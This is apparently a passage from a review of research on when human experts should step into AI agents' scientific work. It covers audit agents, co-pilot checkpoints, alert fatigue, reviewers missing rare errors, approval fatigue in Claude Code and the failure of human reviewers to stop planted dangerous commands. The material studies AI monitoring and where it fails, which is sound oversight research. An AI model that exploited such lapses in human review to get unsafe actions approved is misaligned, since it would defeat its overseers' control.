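It is also unclear how much the reviewers contributed. In a separate test without people, audit agents checked sets of 50 claims from the star project, half of which the researchers had altered to make the results look better. The best auditor had an F1 of 0.965, which combines precision and recall in the same way as the Ask-F1 score. Without the saved record, its F1 fell to 0.268. An auditor this good might have found most of the planted errors in the protein paper by itself. In one session, the audit agent flagged a statistical error, but a reviewer used a figure to show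 that it was not an error, and the agent withdrew the claim. A reviewer can therefore correct the auditor, but the experiment had no third group, with the audit agent's findings alone, to show whether reviewers improve its results on average.

How a system organises its record also affects whether audits catch errors. The researchers ran similar audits on records from Kosmos, another system for automated research. They had altered one claim by raising the share of data available in one colour band from 44.3% to 58.7%. Only three of six audits caught this, because the summary pointed to another file for the true figure. An expert with an hour to review the record could easily miss it for the same reason.

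### An advisor that calls people in

DiscoveryAgent stops after every round, whether or not anything has gone wrong. In *Adaptive AI decision interface for autonomous electronic material discovery*, Dai, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested a system that prompts people when progress slows. They used Polybot, a self-driving laboratory at Argonne National Laboratory, to develop a polymer film that conducts both electrons and ions. Such films could be useful in wearable electronics. Polybot varied conditions such as temperature and deposition speed, then built transistors from the film and measured how well they moved and stored charge.

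A separate algorithm, the "AI advisor", analysed the results as they arrived and compared the performance of different search algorithms. Jie Xu, who led the research, explains in TUN's *New 'AI Advisor' Lets Humans Share Control of Self-Driving Labs* that the advisor prompts the researchers when it detects a decline in performance. They can then change the search strategy or the range of conditions the laboratory explores.

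In Argonne National Laboratory's *"AI adviser" accelerates robotic design of advanced electronic materials*, the AI advisor flagged a decline after 12 trials. The scientists then switched to a different search algorithm, as the advisor had suggested, and widened the range of deposition speeds because the advisor had found that speed contributed most to the improvement so far. The best film after these changes performed about 30% better than the best one before them.

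News reports give a larger gain of 150%, which compares the best film with films made by spin-coating, a standard method in which a spinning surface spreads the solution into a thin layer. That figure measures the whole laboratory's success and doesn't show whether people improved on what Polybot would have done alone.

The 30% gain is more relevant to whether intervention helps, but the best result so far can only improve or stay the same as a laboratory runs more experiments. Dai and colleagues describe one campaign, without a parallel run that kept the original algorithm and range, so the gain doesn't isolate the value of human input. Nor does the fact that the campaign needed only 64 experiments out of more than 4,300 possible combinations of conditions, because search algorithms are designed to test a small fraction of the possibilities.

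The scientists' two decisions may also have contributed differently. Software could have switched the algorithm automatically, since the advisor had already recommended the change, but widening the range of speeds required a judgement about which conditions were worth exploring and safe for the equipment. A useful follow-up experiment would compare the scientists' decisions with automatic acceptance of the advisor's suggestions.

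The advisor's trigger has an advantage over most pause requests because it uses measured results instead of the AI's confidence. A search algorithm that is confident but wrong will still produce disappointing films. However, the advisor needs several results to detect a decline, so some wasted experiments are unavoidable. It would also miss a search that steadily improves the wrong property, and it doesn't guarantee that anyone responds. In the University of Chicago's *'AI advisor' helps scientists steer autonomous labs*, co-author Henry Chan describes the interaction as mostly one-way, with the advisor providing information and people choosing whether to act.

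### Agent Laboratory's co-pilots

*Agent Laboratory* (Schmidgall, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports an early comparison of research with and without human checkpoints. Its pipeline takes a research idea in machine learning and carries out the literature review, experiments and writing. In autonomous mode, the researcher only supplies the idea. In co-pilot mode, the pipeline stops after each subtask, and the researcher either lets it continue or has it repeat the subtask with written notes, for example to add a missing paper to the literature review.

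Ten PhD students rated the autonomous papers, which covered five set questions. Each researcher in co-pilot mode produced one paper on a topic of their own and one on a set question. Both the researchers and outside reviewers rated these papers. The table compares papers whose experiments and text both came from OpenAI's o1-mini.

| Rating | Who rated the co-pilot papers | Autonomous | Co-pilot |
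|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score, out of 10 | Outside reviewers | 3.8 | 4.38 |
| Quality, out of 4 | Outside reviewers | 2.3 | 2.75 |
| Significance, out of 4 | Outside reviewers | 2.2 | 2.25 |
| Quality of experiments, out of 5 | The co-pilots | 3.2 | 2.38 |
| Quality of the report, out of 5 | The co-pilots | 3.2 | 3.13 |
| Usefulness, out of 5 | The co-pilots | 4.3 | 3.75 |

Outside reviewers scored the co-pilot papers slightly higher overall, but both kinds of paper scored well below 5.85, the average for papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The gains were mainly in soundness and clarity, with hardly any in significance, which suggests that the checkpoints helped researchers tidy up their work more than make it important.

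The researchers who had supervised the work were less satisfied, rating the experiments 0.82 points lower than the PhD students had rated the autonomous ones. Schmidgall and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of getting the agents to do exactly what the researchers wanted. Notes at the end of a subtask may not have given the researchers enough control, since the agents had to redo the subtask and could misread the notes again. The participants also asked for better ways to inspect intermediate results.

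Another explanation is that the two groups used different standards. A researcher with a particular experiment in mind notices where the result falls short of it, while an outside reader sees only the paper. The co-pilots also scored the papers on their own topics higher than the papers on set questions, whereas the outside reviewers scored them lower. An expert's satisfaction is therefore a poor substitute for an outside assessment of whether stepping in improved the work.

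The samples were small. The co-pilots' average ratings for each type of topic are all multiples of a quarter, as one would expect from just four people. With so few papers, the 0.58-point difference in overall score could easily be due to chance. The models are also two years old, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

An automated reviewer gave the autonomous papers an average of 6.1 out of 10, while the PhD students gave them 3.8. This gap is a reason to be careful with the quality scores behind the comparison of schedules in *AutoResearchClaw*, because those scores may have come from the pipeline itself.

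### When adding a person lowers accuracy

There is much more evidence on people who make separate, well-defined decisions with an AI's help. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, the AI alone and the two together performed.

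Vaccaro and colleagues expressed each difference as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. On average, people with an AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. An organisation that cared only about measured performance would therefore have done better, on average, to use only the better of the two.

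When people performed better alone than the AI did, the combination of the two outperformed both by 0.46, but when the AI was better alone, the combination did worse than the AI by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study in which people used AI predictions for different tasks.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |
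| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

The AI was equally accurate on both tasks, so the difference came from the people. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Someone who can identify birds notices when the AI has confused two species, while someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one will reject good predictions almost as readily as bad ones.

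A short calculation shows how this lowers accuracy. Suppose the AI is right a share *a* of the time. The person corrects a share *d* of its wrong answers and spoils a share *f* of its right ones. Their accuracy together is

a + (1 − a)·d − a·f

so the person helps only if d/f is greater than a/(1 − a). This is the rule for a single decision point when a spoiled answer costs as much as a missed error and attention costs nothing. For the hotel reviews, accuracy would fall from 73% to 69% if people corrected 30% of the AI's mistakes and spoiled about 17% of its right answers. For the birds, people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's mistakes to reach 90%.

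When an agent is 73% accurate, an expert has to be 2.7 times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one for intervention to break even. At 90% accuracy the ratio is 9, and at 95% it is 19. An expert who improves one agent's work may therefore, with the same skill, make a more accurate agent's work worse.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that giving people explanations or confidence scores for the AI's answer made no significant difference on average. They suggest dividing the task so that the AI does only the parts where it is clearly better. Only three of the experiments had tried a fixed division of this kind, and their average result was positive, at 0.22, but too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

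### Tasks on which people know more

The average that Vaccaro and colleagues report over 106 experiments hides very wide variation. The type of task explains part of this variation. When people chose from a fixed set of options, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.27. When people created something, such as a text or an image, the combination did better by 0.19. The second result could be due to chance, because it includes only 34 of the 370 comparisons, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically reliable.

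Research involves both choosing between options, such as deciding whether a compound passed a test, and work closer to creation, such as forming a hypothesis. DiscoveryAgent's checkpoint is at the creative step, which is consistent with the meta-analysis. However, its single steered run is too little evidence to confirm that the same pattern holds for scientific agents.

Experts can also know more than an AI about one part of a task while doing worse overall. Suppose an agent gets 90% of its analyses right and a biologist working alone would get 80% right. If most of the agent's mistakes involve gene families, which the biologist knows well, the biologist can improve the results by checking only those analyses, but might lower accuracy by checking everything. Someone who compared only overall accuracy might leave the biologist out and miss this improvement.

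The standard that Vaccaro and colleagues used is demanding in another way, because it compares the human-AI combination with whichever of the two did better alone. A research team often has to choose between them before anyone knows which is better, and a new scientific question may have no answer key to check against. The meta-analysis also excluded tasks that only a person and an AI together can do, because it required a score for each alone. Much of the work in a long research project may consist of such tasks.

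These results do not support the general assumption that an expert's approval makes a result more reliable. The experiments ended in 2023, and models have improved much since then, so there are probably more tasks now on which the AI is better alone. In the experiments, adding a person on such tasks lowered performance. The case for involving an expert is strongest when the team can name relevant knowledge that the expert has and the agent lacks.

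### Judging before or after seeing the AI's answer

None of the studies so far shows when an expert should step in. DiscoveryAgent's protein project and Agent Laboratory compared some involvement with none, but neither varied the timing of the checkpoints. DiscoveryAgent's error-finding study varied the reviewers' tools, and the AI advisor's campaign had no comparison run. In over 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the analysis could hardly compare this order with others. In their review of empirical studies from 2018 to 2024, Göndöcs, Horváth and Dörfler note that research often overlooks how the interaction between people and AI unfolds.

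Some experiments in medicine have varied whether the clinician or the AI judges first. The concern is that a doctor who sees the AI's answer first may look for evidence that supports it, which is one form of automation bias. A doctor who judges first forms an independent opinion, but may then be reluctant to abandon it.

In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with the help of an AI. They either saw the AI's findings from the start or recorded their own provisional findings first. Those who recorded their own findings first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a second opinion from a colleague. Recording provisional findings did not slow them down.

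Judging first therefore made the radiologists more independent of the AI but not clearly better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Whether that independence helps depends on how accurate the AI is. Suppose that judging first raises the share of wrong answers a person corrects from 30% to 50%, and the share of right answers they change to wrong ones from 5% to 10%. Accuracy would then rise by 2.5 percentage points with an AI that is right 70% of the time, but fall by 2.5 points with one that is right 90% of the time.

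*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared the two orders in a randomised trial in which 70 clinicians diagnosed cases with the help of a language model. Clinicians who saw the model's opinion first scored 85% on average, and those who gave their own first scored 82%, a difference that was not statistically significant. With conventional resources, such as reference works, clinicians scored 75%. The model alone scored 90%, which did not differ significantly from the score for either order. As in the meta-analysis, clinicians did better with the AI's help, but there was no sign that they did better than the AI alone.

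In both orders, the model also wrote a summary of where its opinion and the clinician's agreed and disagreed. This may have mattered more than who went first, because it directed the clinician's attention to the points in dispute. An agent could do something similar at a checkpoint if the scientist wrote down the result they expected before reading the agent's analysis. The comparison would take a few minutes and help the scientist notice a surprising result they might otherwise have accepted.

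These findings may not fully apply to long projects. A radiologist reads one image and gives one answer, and both orders take only a few minutes. A scientist who steps into an agent's work at the design stage instead of the analysis stage sees different material and can change different things. The medical experiments are evidence about how to arrange a single review, while the evidence about which stage to choose still comes mainly from the tests with scripted experts.

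## Studies of overload: what too many requests do to experts

In the medical experiments on who should judge first, people handled one case at a time. But an expert who supervises agents may receive dozens of requests a day. The queue calculation estimates only how long those requests wait, and it assumes that the expert's judgment is as good on the last request as on the first. Studies of clinicians, radiologists and programmers, who face long runs of similar decisions, give reasons to doubt this.

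At least four mechanisms can lower *d*, the chance that the expert catches an error and fixes it in time:

- *Alert fatigue:* people respond to a smaller share of warnings when they receive many of them, especially repeats.
- *Falling vigilance:* people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, even if nobody hurries them.
- *Interruption costs:* after answering a request, people need time to pick up their own work again.
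- *Automation bias:* people trust the AI's output too readily.

A remedy for one of these problems may not help with another. For example, delivering requests in batches reduces interruptions but leaves the expert with just as many warnings to read.

### Warnings that clinicians override

Hospital software warns clinicians when a prescription could interact with another drug or trigger an allergy, and they override most of these warnings. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites research that found override rates of 49% to 96% for drug-interaction warnings, with a median of 87%. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* describes two large medical centres where the override rate for allergy warnings rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013.

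An override does not prove inattention, because the clinician may know of an exception or have seen the same message before, as *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out. Emergency-department records in *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* suggest that doctors pay somewhat more attention when the risk is higher. They overrode 64% of 102,887 warnings overall, including 69% of those for the least ill patients and still 57% of those for the most severely ill.

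In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested two explanations for alert fatigue: overload, in which people have too much to read and much of it is uninformative, and desensitisation, in which people respond less to a warning as they get used to it. They used records from 112 primary-care clinicians, who received about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug warnings.

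The results for reminders mostly supported overload as an explanation. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per patient visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats. The number of patients or visits they handled made no clear difference. Ancker and colleagues also followed six newly introduced reminders and found no steady decline in acceptance over the months.

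If each additional reminder lowers the acceptance rate by 30%, sending more than about three per visit would mean that clinicians accept fewer in total. Suppose clinicians who receive three reminders per visit accept 20% of them, or 0.6 per visit, which is close to the typical figures in the study. Those who receive four would accept 14%, or 0.56 per visit, and those who receive five would accept about 10%, or 0.49.

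This calculation treats a difference between clinicians as the effect of adding reminders, but the study did not change the number any one clinician received. Clinicians with more reminders may have had more complicated patients. Clinicians who received more drug warnings per visit also accepted more reminders, which doesn't fit simple overload. They accepted under 1% of the drug warnings, so that rate could hardly fall further. Earlier research is also mixed. Ancker and colleagues cite a review that found no link between the number of alerts and the share overridden, and a study in which the response to one kind of alert fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, which is consistent with desensitisation.

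Cutting low-value warnings seems to help. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a large medical centre whose new system produced an average of 48 warnings per admission. A later review judged 92% of them clinically insignificant. The hospital withdrew the system and redesigned it with stricter criteria, which cut the number of warnings by 75% and improved acceptance. About four of the 48 warnings per admission were significant. If the redesigned system kept all four, they would make up a third of the remaining twelve, compared with one in twelve before.

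A research team could prune an agent's requests in the same way, by recording which kinds lead an expert to change something. The team would also need to check some of the discarded requests, because careless approvals would distort this record, just as they would distort SmartPause's estimates.

### When errors become rare

Even after pruning removes the requests that don't matter, nearly all the remaining ones may concern correct steps if the agent is good at its work, and people are poor at finding the few wrong ones. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an early experiment in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

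Radiologists show the same pattern. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 normal ones into a hospital's routine screening over nine months. This raised the share of cancers only from about 0.3% to 1%, and none of the 14 radiologists reported noticing that a case was planted. They missed 30% of the planted cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 planted cases in one sitting, half of them with cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed during routine screening.

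The second setting had a different share of cancers, and the radiologists there also knew that they were in a study and that no patient depended on them. One would expect this knowledge to make them less careful, so it probably doesn't explain their better result.

These miss rates give a rough idea of what happens as an agent improves. If it makes mistakes in 500 of 1,000 steps and reviewers miss 12% of them, 60 get through. If it makes ten mistakes and reviewers miss 30%, three get through. The better agent's work is still safer, but reviewers now have to read about 140 correct steps for every mistake they catch, compared with about one before.

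Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that in most studies people can still tell targets from other items but demand more evidence before they report one. The radiologists' false alarms fell from 27% to 20% when cancers were rare, which fits this account, although chance could explain the fall. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 people, attributes the misses to drifting attention instead. The remedy depends on the cause, since shorter sessions should help a reviewer whose mind wanders, while one who has stopped expecting errors may need reminders that they occur.

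Feedback may also matter. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments on spotting road hazards and abnormal blood cells in which the effect appeared only when people learned after each decision whether they were right. Hearing repeatedly that nothing was wrong probably led them to stop expecting problems. Scientists seldom get such quick feedback on an agent's work, so the effect could be weaker for them. A long run of projects without visible trouble might still lower their expectations of problems, but more slowly.

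### The cost of an interruption

A request that takes a minute to answer can set an expert back by more than a minute. Ancker and colleagues cite research suggesting that frequent false alarms divide people's attention and so worsen their performance on the task they were already doing. The expert also has to remember where they were, and there is more to remember in the middle of a derivation than between two emails.

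Suppose, for illustration, that an expert receives eight requests in an eight-hour day, needs three minutes to answer each and takes ten minutes to resume their own work after each interruption. The requests take 104 minutes if the expert answers each one as it arrives, and 44 minutes if the expert answers them in two batches. Batching saves an hour, but each request waits about two hours on average.

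The queue calculation values ten minutes of the expert's time at half an hour of project work and counts each hour of delay as six minutes of project work lost. At these rates, two batches save expert time worth three hours of project work but lose 1.6 hours to delays. One batch at the end of the day saves 3.5 hours but loses 3.2. Batching therefore helps up to a point, provided the agents have other work to do while they wait. A request about an overheating reaction should not wait for a batch.

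The timing of requests matters as well as their number. Horvitz's work suggests that a request between two tasks should disrupt the expert less than one in the middle of a task. But waiting for a break may harm the work, because an agent that holds a question about a dataset until lunch may have built half an analysis on that dataset by then.

### Accepting the AI's errors and overruling its correct answers

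Automation bias can occur even when experts aren't tired or facing a long queue. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* describes early studies in which experienced pilots made dangerous decisions in a simulator after faulty advice, and radiologists missed cancers after flawed computer recommendations. The article argues that the opposite mistake, overruling correct advice, has become more important as AI has improved. People do this because they feel responsible for contributing something and underestimate the system's accuracy. This is one explanation for Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that adding a person often lowers accuracy when the AI alone outperforms the person.

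Both mistakes may appear in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, where a person read mammograms after an AI. Across 1,760 observations, the second readers missed 45 cancers. The AI had also missed 32 of these. It had correctly flagged the other 13, but the readers dismissed them.

Automation bias may explain the 32 shared misses if readers relaxed because the AI had found nothing. But most of the missed cancers were small or subtle, and a radiologist working alone might also have overlooked them. Distinguishing between these explanations would require readings of the same images without the AI. The 13 dismissed cancers are easier to interpret because the AI had flagged them and the readers overruled it. Training readers to distrust the AI might therefore help them catch some of the 32 cancers but also lead them to dismiss more cancers that the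 AI correctly flags.

### How programmers supervise coding agents

More people have supervised AI agents in programming than in any other profession, so programmers provide the best data on approvals. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally asked users for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

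Users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the agent's plans for whole tasks, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The same people refuse far more often when a request covers a larger decision. This fits the case for a few important checkpoints, but it doesn't prove that users read plans more carefully. Plans leave more room for taste, so a programmer may reject a sound one because they prefer another approach.

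Experienced users approve fewer of an agent's steps individually. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent work without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent in a larger share of its turns (stretches of work from start to stop), about 9% compared with 5% for new users. In about a third of the interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

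Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action (checkpoints) to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong (interjections). This is plausible, but people who reach 750 sessions may have worked differently from the start. People who approve every action also have less need to interrupt, because they can stop the agent by refusing permission. The data don't show whether experienced users interrupted at the right moments or how many errors they let pass.

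Anthropic's second study measured how often reviewers catch dangerous commands. The company hired 1,053 testers and told them only that it was a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect, because only the displayed text had changed. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session, but only about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

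An automated check called auto mode blocked 89.0% of the same commands, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers stopped only six that it had allowed, so adding their judgement to the automated check would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

Anthropic published this study to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had a commercial interest in the result. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, so they may have been less careful than at work. The published comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often people or auto mode wrongly stopped safe ones. The decline during a session is consistent with fatigue, but the testers may also have come to expect, after 50 harmless requests, that the next would be harmless. Even so, 13.6% is very low for commands chosen to be clearly dangerous.

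### Twice the output and less review

Overload can also build up over months in an organisation. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had asked them to double their output with AI. The study measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues usually review before merging. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the average number per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 to 44.3 a month.

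The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | About 19% | About 84% |

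When the number of requests doubled, the median reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have kept the amount of detailed review steady and handled the rest with quick approvals. Three a month should not be read as the limit of what a person can do, since these developers also had their own code to write.

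Two measures of quality hardly changed. He and colleagues describe the share of pull requests that developers merged as essentially flat, although it fell from 91% to 85%. The share that reversed an earlier change also fell slightly. These results are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, because developers would probably have reversed more changes if they had merged much more faulty code and it had caused obvious trouble.

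Merge and reversal rates are poor evidence that review still worked. A high merge rate can mean good code or lenient reviewers. A change is reversed only after someone notices a fault, and a fault may stay hidden for years or make the code harder to maintain without breaking it. Suppose that 10% of changes used to be faulty and reviewers caught half of them, so 5% got through. If better tools reduced the faults to 6% but reviewers caught only one in six, 5% would still get through. The reversal rate would stay the same even though reviewers caught a much smaller share of the faults. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and maintenance problems.

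When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and adjusted for size, those written by AI were as likely as others to get a human review, drew about 9% more comments, and took about 20% longer from the first human review to completion. The fall in review affected the company's code as a whole.

Evidence from other organisations is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traces of AI, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with such traces. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell below 30%. In repositories that stayed active throughout,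 it fell only to about 40%, from about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use.

Some of the missing review may be deliberate. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) looked at projects that merge some changes without review. These projects merged 69% of agent-written tests without review, but only 25% of agents' bug fixes. For human-written changes, the unreviewed share varied only from 8% to 14% across types. The projects seem to have saved their reviewers for changes that could do more damage, much as the emergency doctors paid more attention to warnings about the sickest patients.

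### Telling good work from inattention

An approval rate can therefore be high because the agent makes few errors or because the expert misses many. If 3% of an agent's actions are wrong and the expert rejects exactly those, the approval rate is 97%. If 20% are wrong and the expert catches only 15% of those errors, the rate is also 97%, but 17 of every 100 actions are errors that the expert let through.

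Planted errors can tell these cases apart, because the team knows how many errors the expert should have found. Evans and colleagues and Anthropic both used this method. For an agent in a laboratory, it could work as follows:

1. The team collects mistakes that the agent has made in real projects, such as a wrong unit or a missing control experiment.
2. It inserts copies into ordinary requests, at a rate low enough that the expert doesn't start to expect them. It also plants some unusual but correct steps.
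3. The software holds back any planted error that the expert approves, so that it never reaches an instrument or a paper.
4. The team counts how many planted errors the expert caught (*d*) and how many correct steps they rejected (part of *f*), and compares results from early and late in a session.
5. It tells the expert afterwards which steps it planted.

The experts should agree to the test beforehand, as the radiologists did. The test needs the unusual but correct steps because an expert who rejects everything would catch every planted error.

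The main difficulty is that each expert sees few planted errors. If an expert catches seven out of ten, their true detection rate could be between about 35% and 93%. A scientist who answers five requests a week, with one planted error in every twenty requests, would see about 13 planted errors in a year. A single laboratory could therefore detect a very inattentive reviewer but not a modest decline in attention. It would learn more by pooling results with other laboratories or by running occasional sessions with many planted errors, although such sessions would overstate how alert people normally are.

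Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert. Airport security software projects images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of luggage and tells screeners when they have found one. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested a similar idea with 102 students who searched for a letter T among Ls. A T appeared in 10% of the ordinary trials. When the researchers mixed 50 extra trials, each containing a T, into 250 ordinary ones and gave feedback on the extra trials, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials, with hardly any more false alarms.

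In a second experiment, people searched for two letters, and the benefit for each letter grew with how often the researchers planted it. Planting wrong units might therefore help a chemist spot wrong units but do little to help them spot a flawed comparison between groups. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve detection compared with having two people read each image. The evidence that planted errors can measure attention is thus stronger than the evidence that they improve it. If they do improve it, the catch rate measured with planted errors will be higher than the rate without them.

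### From clinics and code to laboratories

Findings about clinicians and programmers apply only partly to scientists. The typical clinician in Ancker and colleagues' study received more than 4,000 reminders and nearly 1,000 drug warnings a year, while the astronomer who used DiscoveryAgent had 16 rounds in which to steer it. Sixteen decisions are unlikely to cause alert fatigue, so the results for clinicians apply mainly to systems that ask scientists to approve individual commands or measurements. A scientist supervising such a system is in much the same position as a Claude Code user.

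Rare errors cause a different problem, which depends on the share of requests that contain an error as well as on the number of requests. Scientists' agents still make frequent mistakes, so this may not be scientists' main difficulty yet, but it should grow as the agents improve. It could also be worse in science than in radiology, because a radiologist knows what a tumour tends to look like, while an analysis can go wrong in ways that nobody has listed.

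Interruptions could be more disruptive when decisions take longer. A programmer can often judge a command from one line, but a biologist who has to decide whether an association is real may need to recall the details of a whole project. However, a scientist who expects to spend an hour on a decision is less likely to approve it without thinking. Anthropic's figures for plans and commands fit this, but they come from programmers.

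The largest difference between programmers and scientists is how easily they can check their decisions. Programmers can run tests in minutes and reverse a bad change, while a scientist may wait months to learn that an approved hypothesis was wrong, and may never learn that a rejected one was right. Scientists therefore have little chance to notice when their attention has slipped. In the DiscoveryAgent error-finding study, reviewers with only the paper and code found almost none of the planted errors in an hour, although they had just one paper to read and no queue.

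None of these studies measured the workload of scientists who supervise agents. DiscoveryAgent reports reducing approval fatigue, but only in one astronomer's project. A laboratory could start with records that are easy to collect: how many requests each scientist receives, how long they spend on each, whether they open the underlying data before approving, and how many planted errors they catch in the first and last hours of the day.

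## Research projects and interviews: when scientists step in and what they want to decide

Some research teams have published accounts of when and why they stepped into an agent's work. Their projects addressed open questions, which most experiments avoid. A team usually carries out such a project only once, so its account shows what followed an intervention but not what would have happened without it. In interviews and surveys, scientists have also said what they want to check and decide.

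### Nine interventions in ten weeks

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* describes a project in which one agent spent about ten weeks trying to improve an image-recognition network with an unusual design. The agent tested about a hundred hypotheses, one at a time, using around 2,400 hours of graphics-processor time. People intervened nine times, only on strategy, and the paper lists every intervention.

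| | When | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start of phase 1 | Set the research question, design constraints, computing budget and workflow |
| 2 | During phase 1 | Told the agent to end its turn after submitting a job, instead of checking the queue itself |
| 3 | Between phases 1 and 1b | Gave it access to the literature, required it to base hypotheses on what it read, and allowed it to change the code |
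| 4 | Between phases 1b and 2 | Allowed a larger network, chose harder images, and told it to retune the training |
| 5 | During phase 2 | Pointed out that progress had levelled off and asked for structural ideas |
| 6 | During phase 2 | Made it read its whole research log at the start of each session and keep a summary |
| 7 | Between phases 2 and 3 | Asked for bolder hypotheses, required a check of each one's novelty, and listed five example directions |
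| 8 | Start of phase 3 | Switched to ImageNet-1K, a large standard set of images |
| 9 | End of phase 3 | Stopped the project after 18 hypotheses in this phase, when progress had levelled off again |

The nine interventions average about one a week, or one for every eleven hypotheses. Three came while a phase was under way, and the other six came at the start, at the end or between phases. The list includes no pause requests from the agent.

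The count understates how much people shaped the work. Before the first experiment, they set a workflow rule that affected every later choice. The agent was to keep a change only if it beat the best result so far. It could never accept a temporary loss on the way to a better design, so it had good reason to propose small, safe changes. The paper attributes most of the agent's caution to this rule, and the rest to its reluctance to try bold changes after earlier ones failed and its attachment to familiar literature.

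The seventh intervention included five example directions, one of which was to keep only the strongest connections between parts of the network. The agent's hypotheses in phase 3 included adaptations of all five, and the paper acknowledges that the list shaped the direction of the research. We can't tell from a single run which of the five the agent would have found without the list. Hints did not always work, though. The agent failed to discover some findings that its brief had explicitly named.

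The agent's productivity changed most clearly around the third intervention. It improved quickly at first, then stalled for dozens of hypotheses, and progressed again when it gained access to the literature. However, people also allowed it to change the code at that point, and a stalled search sometimes recovers without help. If the literature was what helped, earlier access would have saved a lot of computing time. A typical experiment took about two and a half hours, so thirty fruitless ones would have taken about 75 hours.

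Later interventions also had less room to improve the results. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, one early hypothesis produced about 80% of the total gain in accuracy.

### Mathematicians who restart their searches

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) followed 11 mathematicians who stepped in far more often. The mathematicians spent three months using AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for solutions by repeatedly rewriting a computer program. The user describes the problem and supplies a simple starting program and an evaluation function that scores each new version. Language models propose changes, and the system builds on the versions that score well. A search can last several days and produce tens of thousands of programs.

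The mathematicians set up more than 2,300 searches, an average of about 16 per person per week. They usually ran more than one for each problem. In an example that Bäuerle and colleagues call representative, a mathematician ran a series of short searches, adjusting the set-up along the way, before letting any run for several days.

Some of these adjustments changed the goal of the search. One participant, a mathematician, wanted to cut every edge in a geometric problem with as few hyperplanes (flat surfaces in a space of many dimensions) as possible. The search stalled because the score did not show how close a failed attempt had come. The mathematician suggested giving partial credit for cutting most of the edges, but warned that cutting 99% of them is a very different problem from cutting them all. A member of the development team proposed a large penalty for missed edges, so that the search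 could try incomplete solutions but still favour complete ones.

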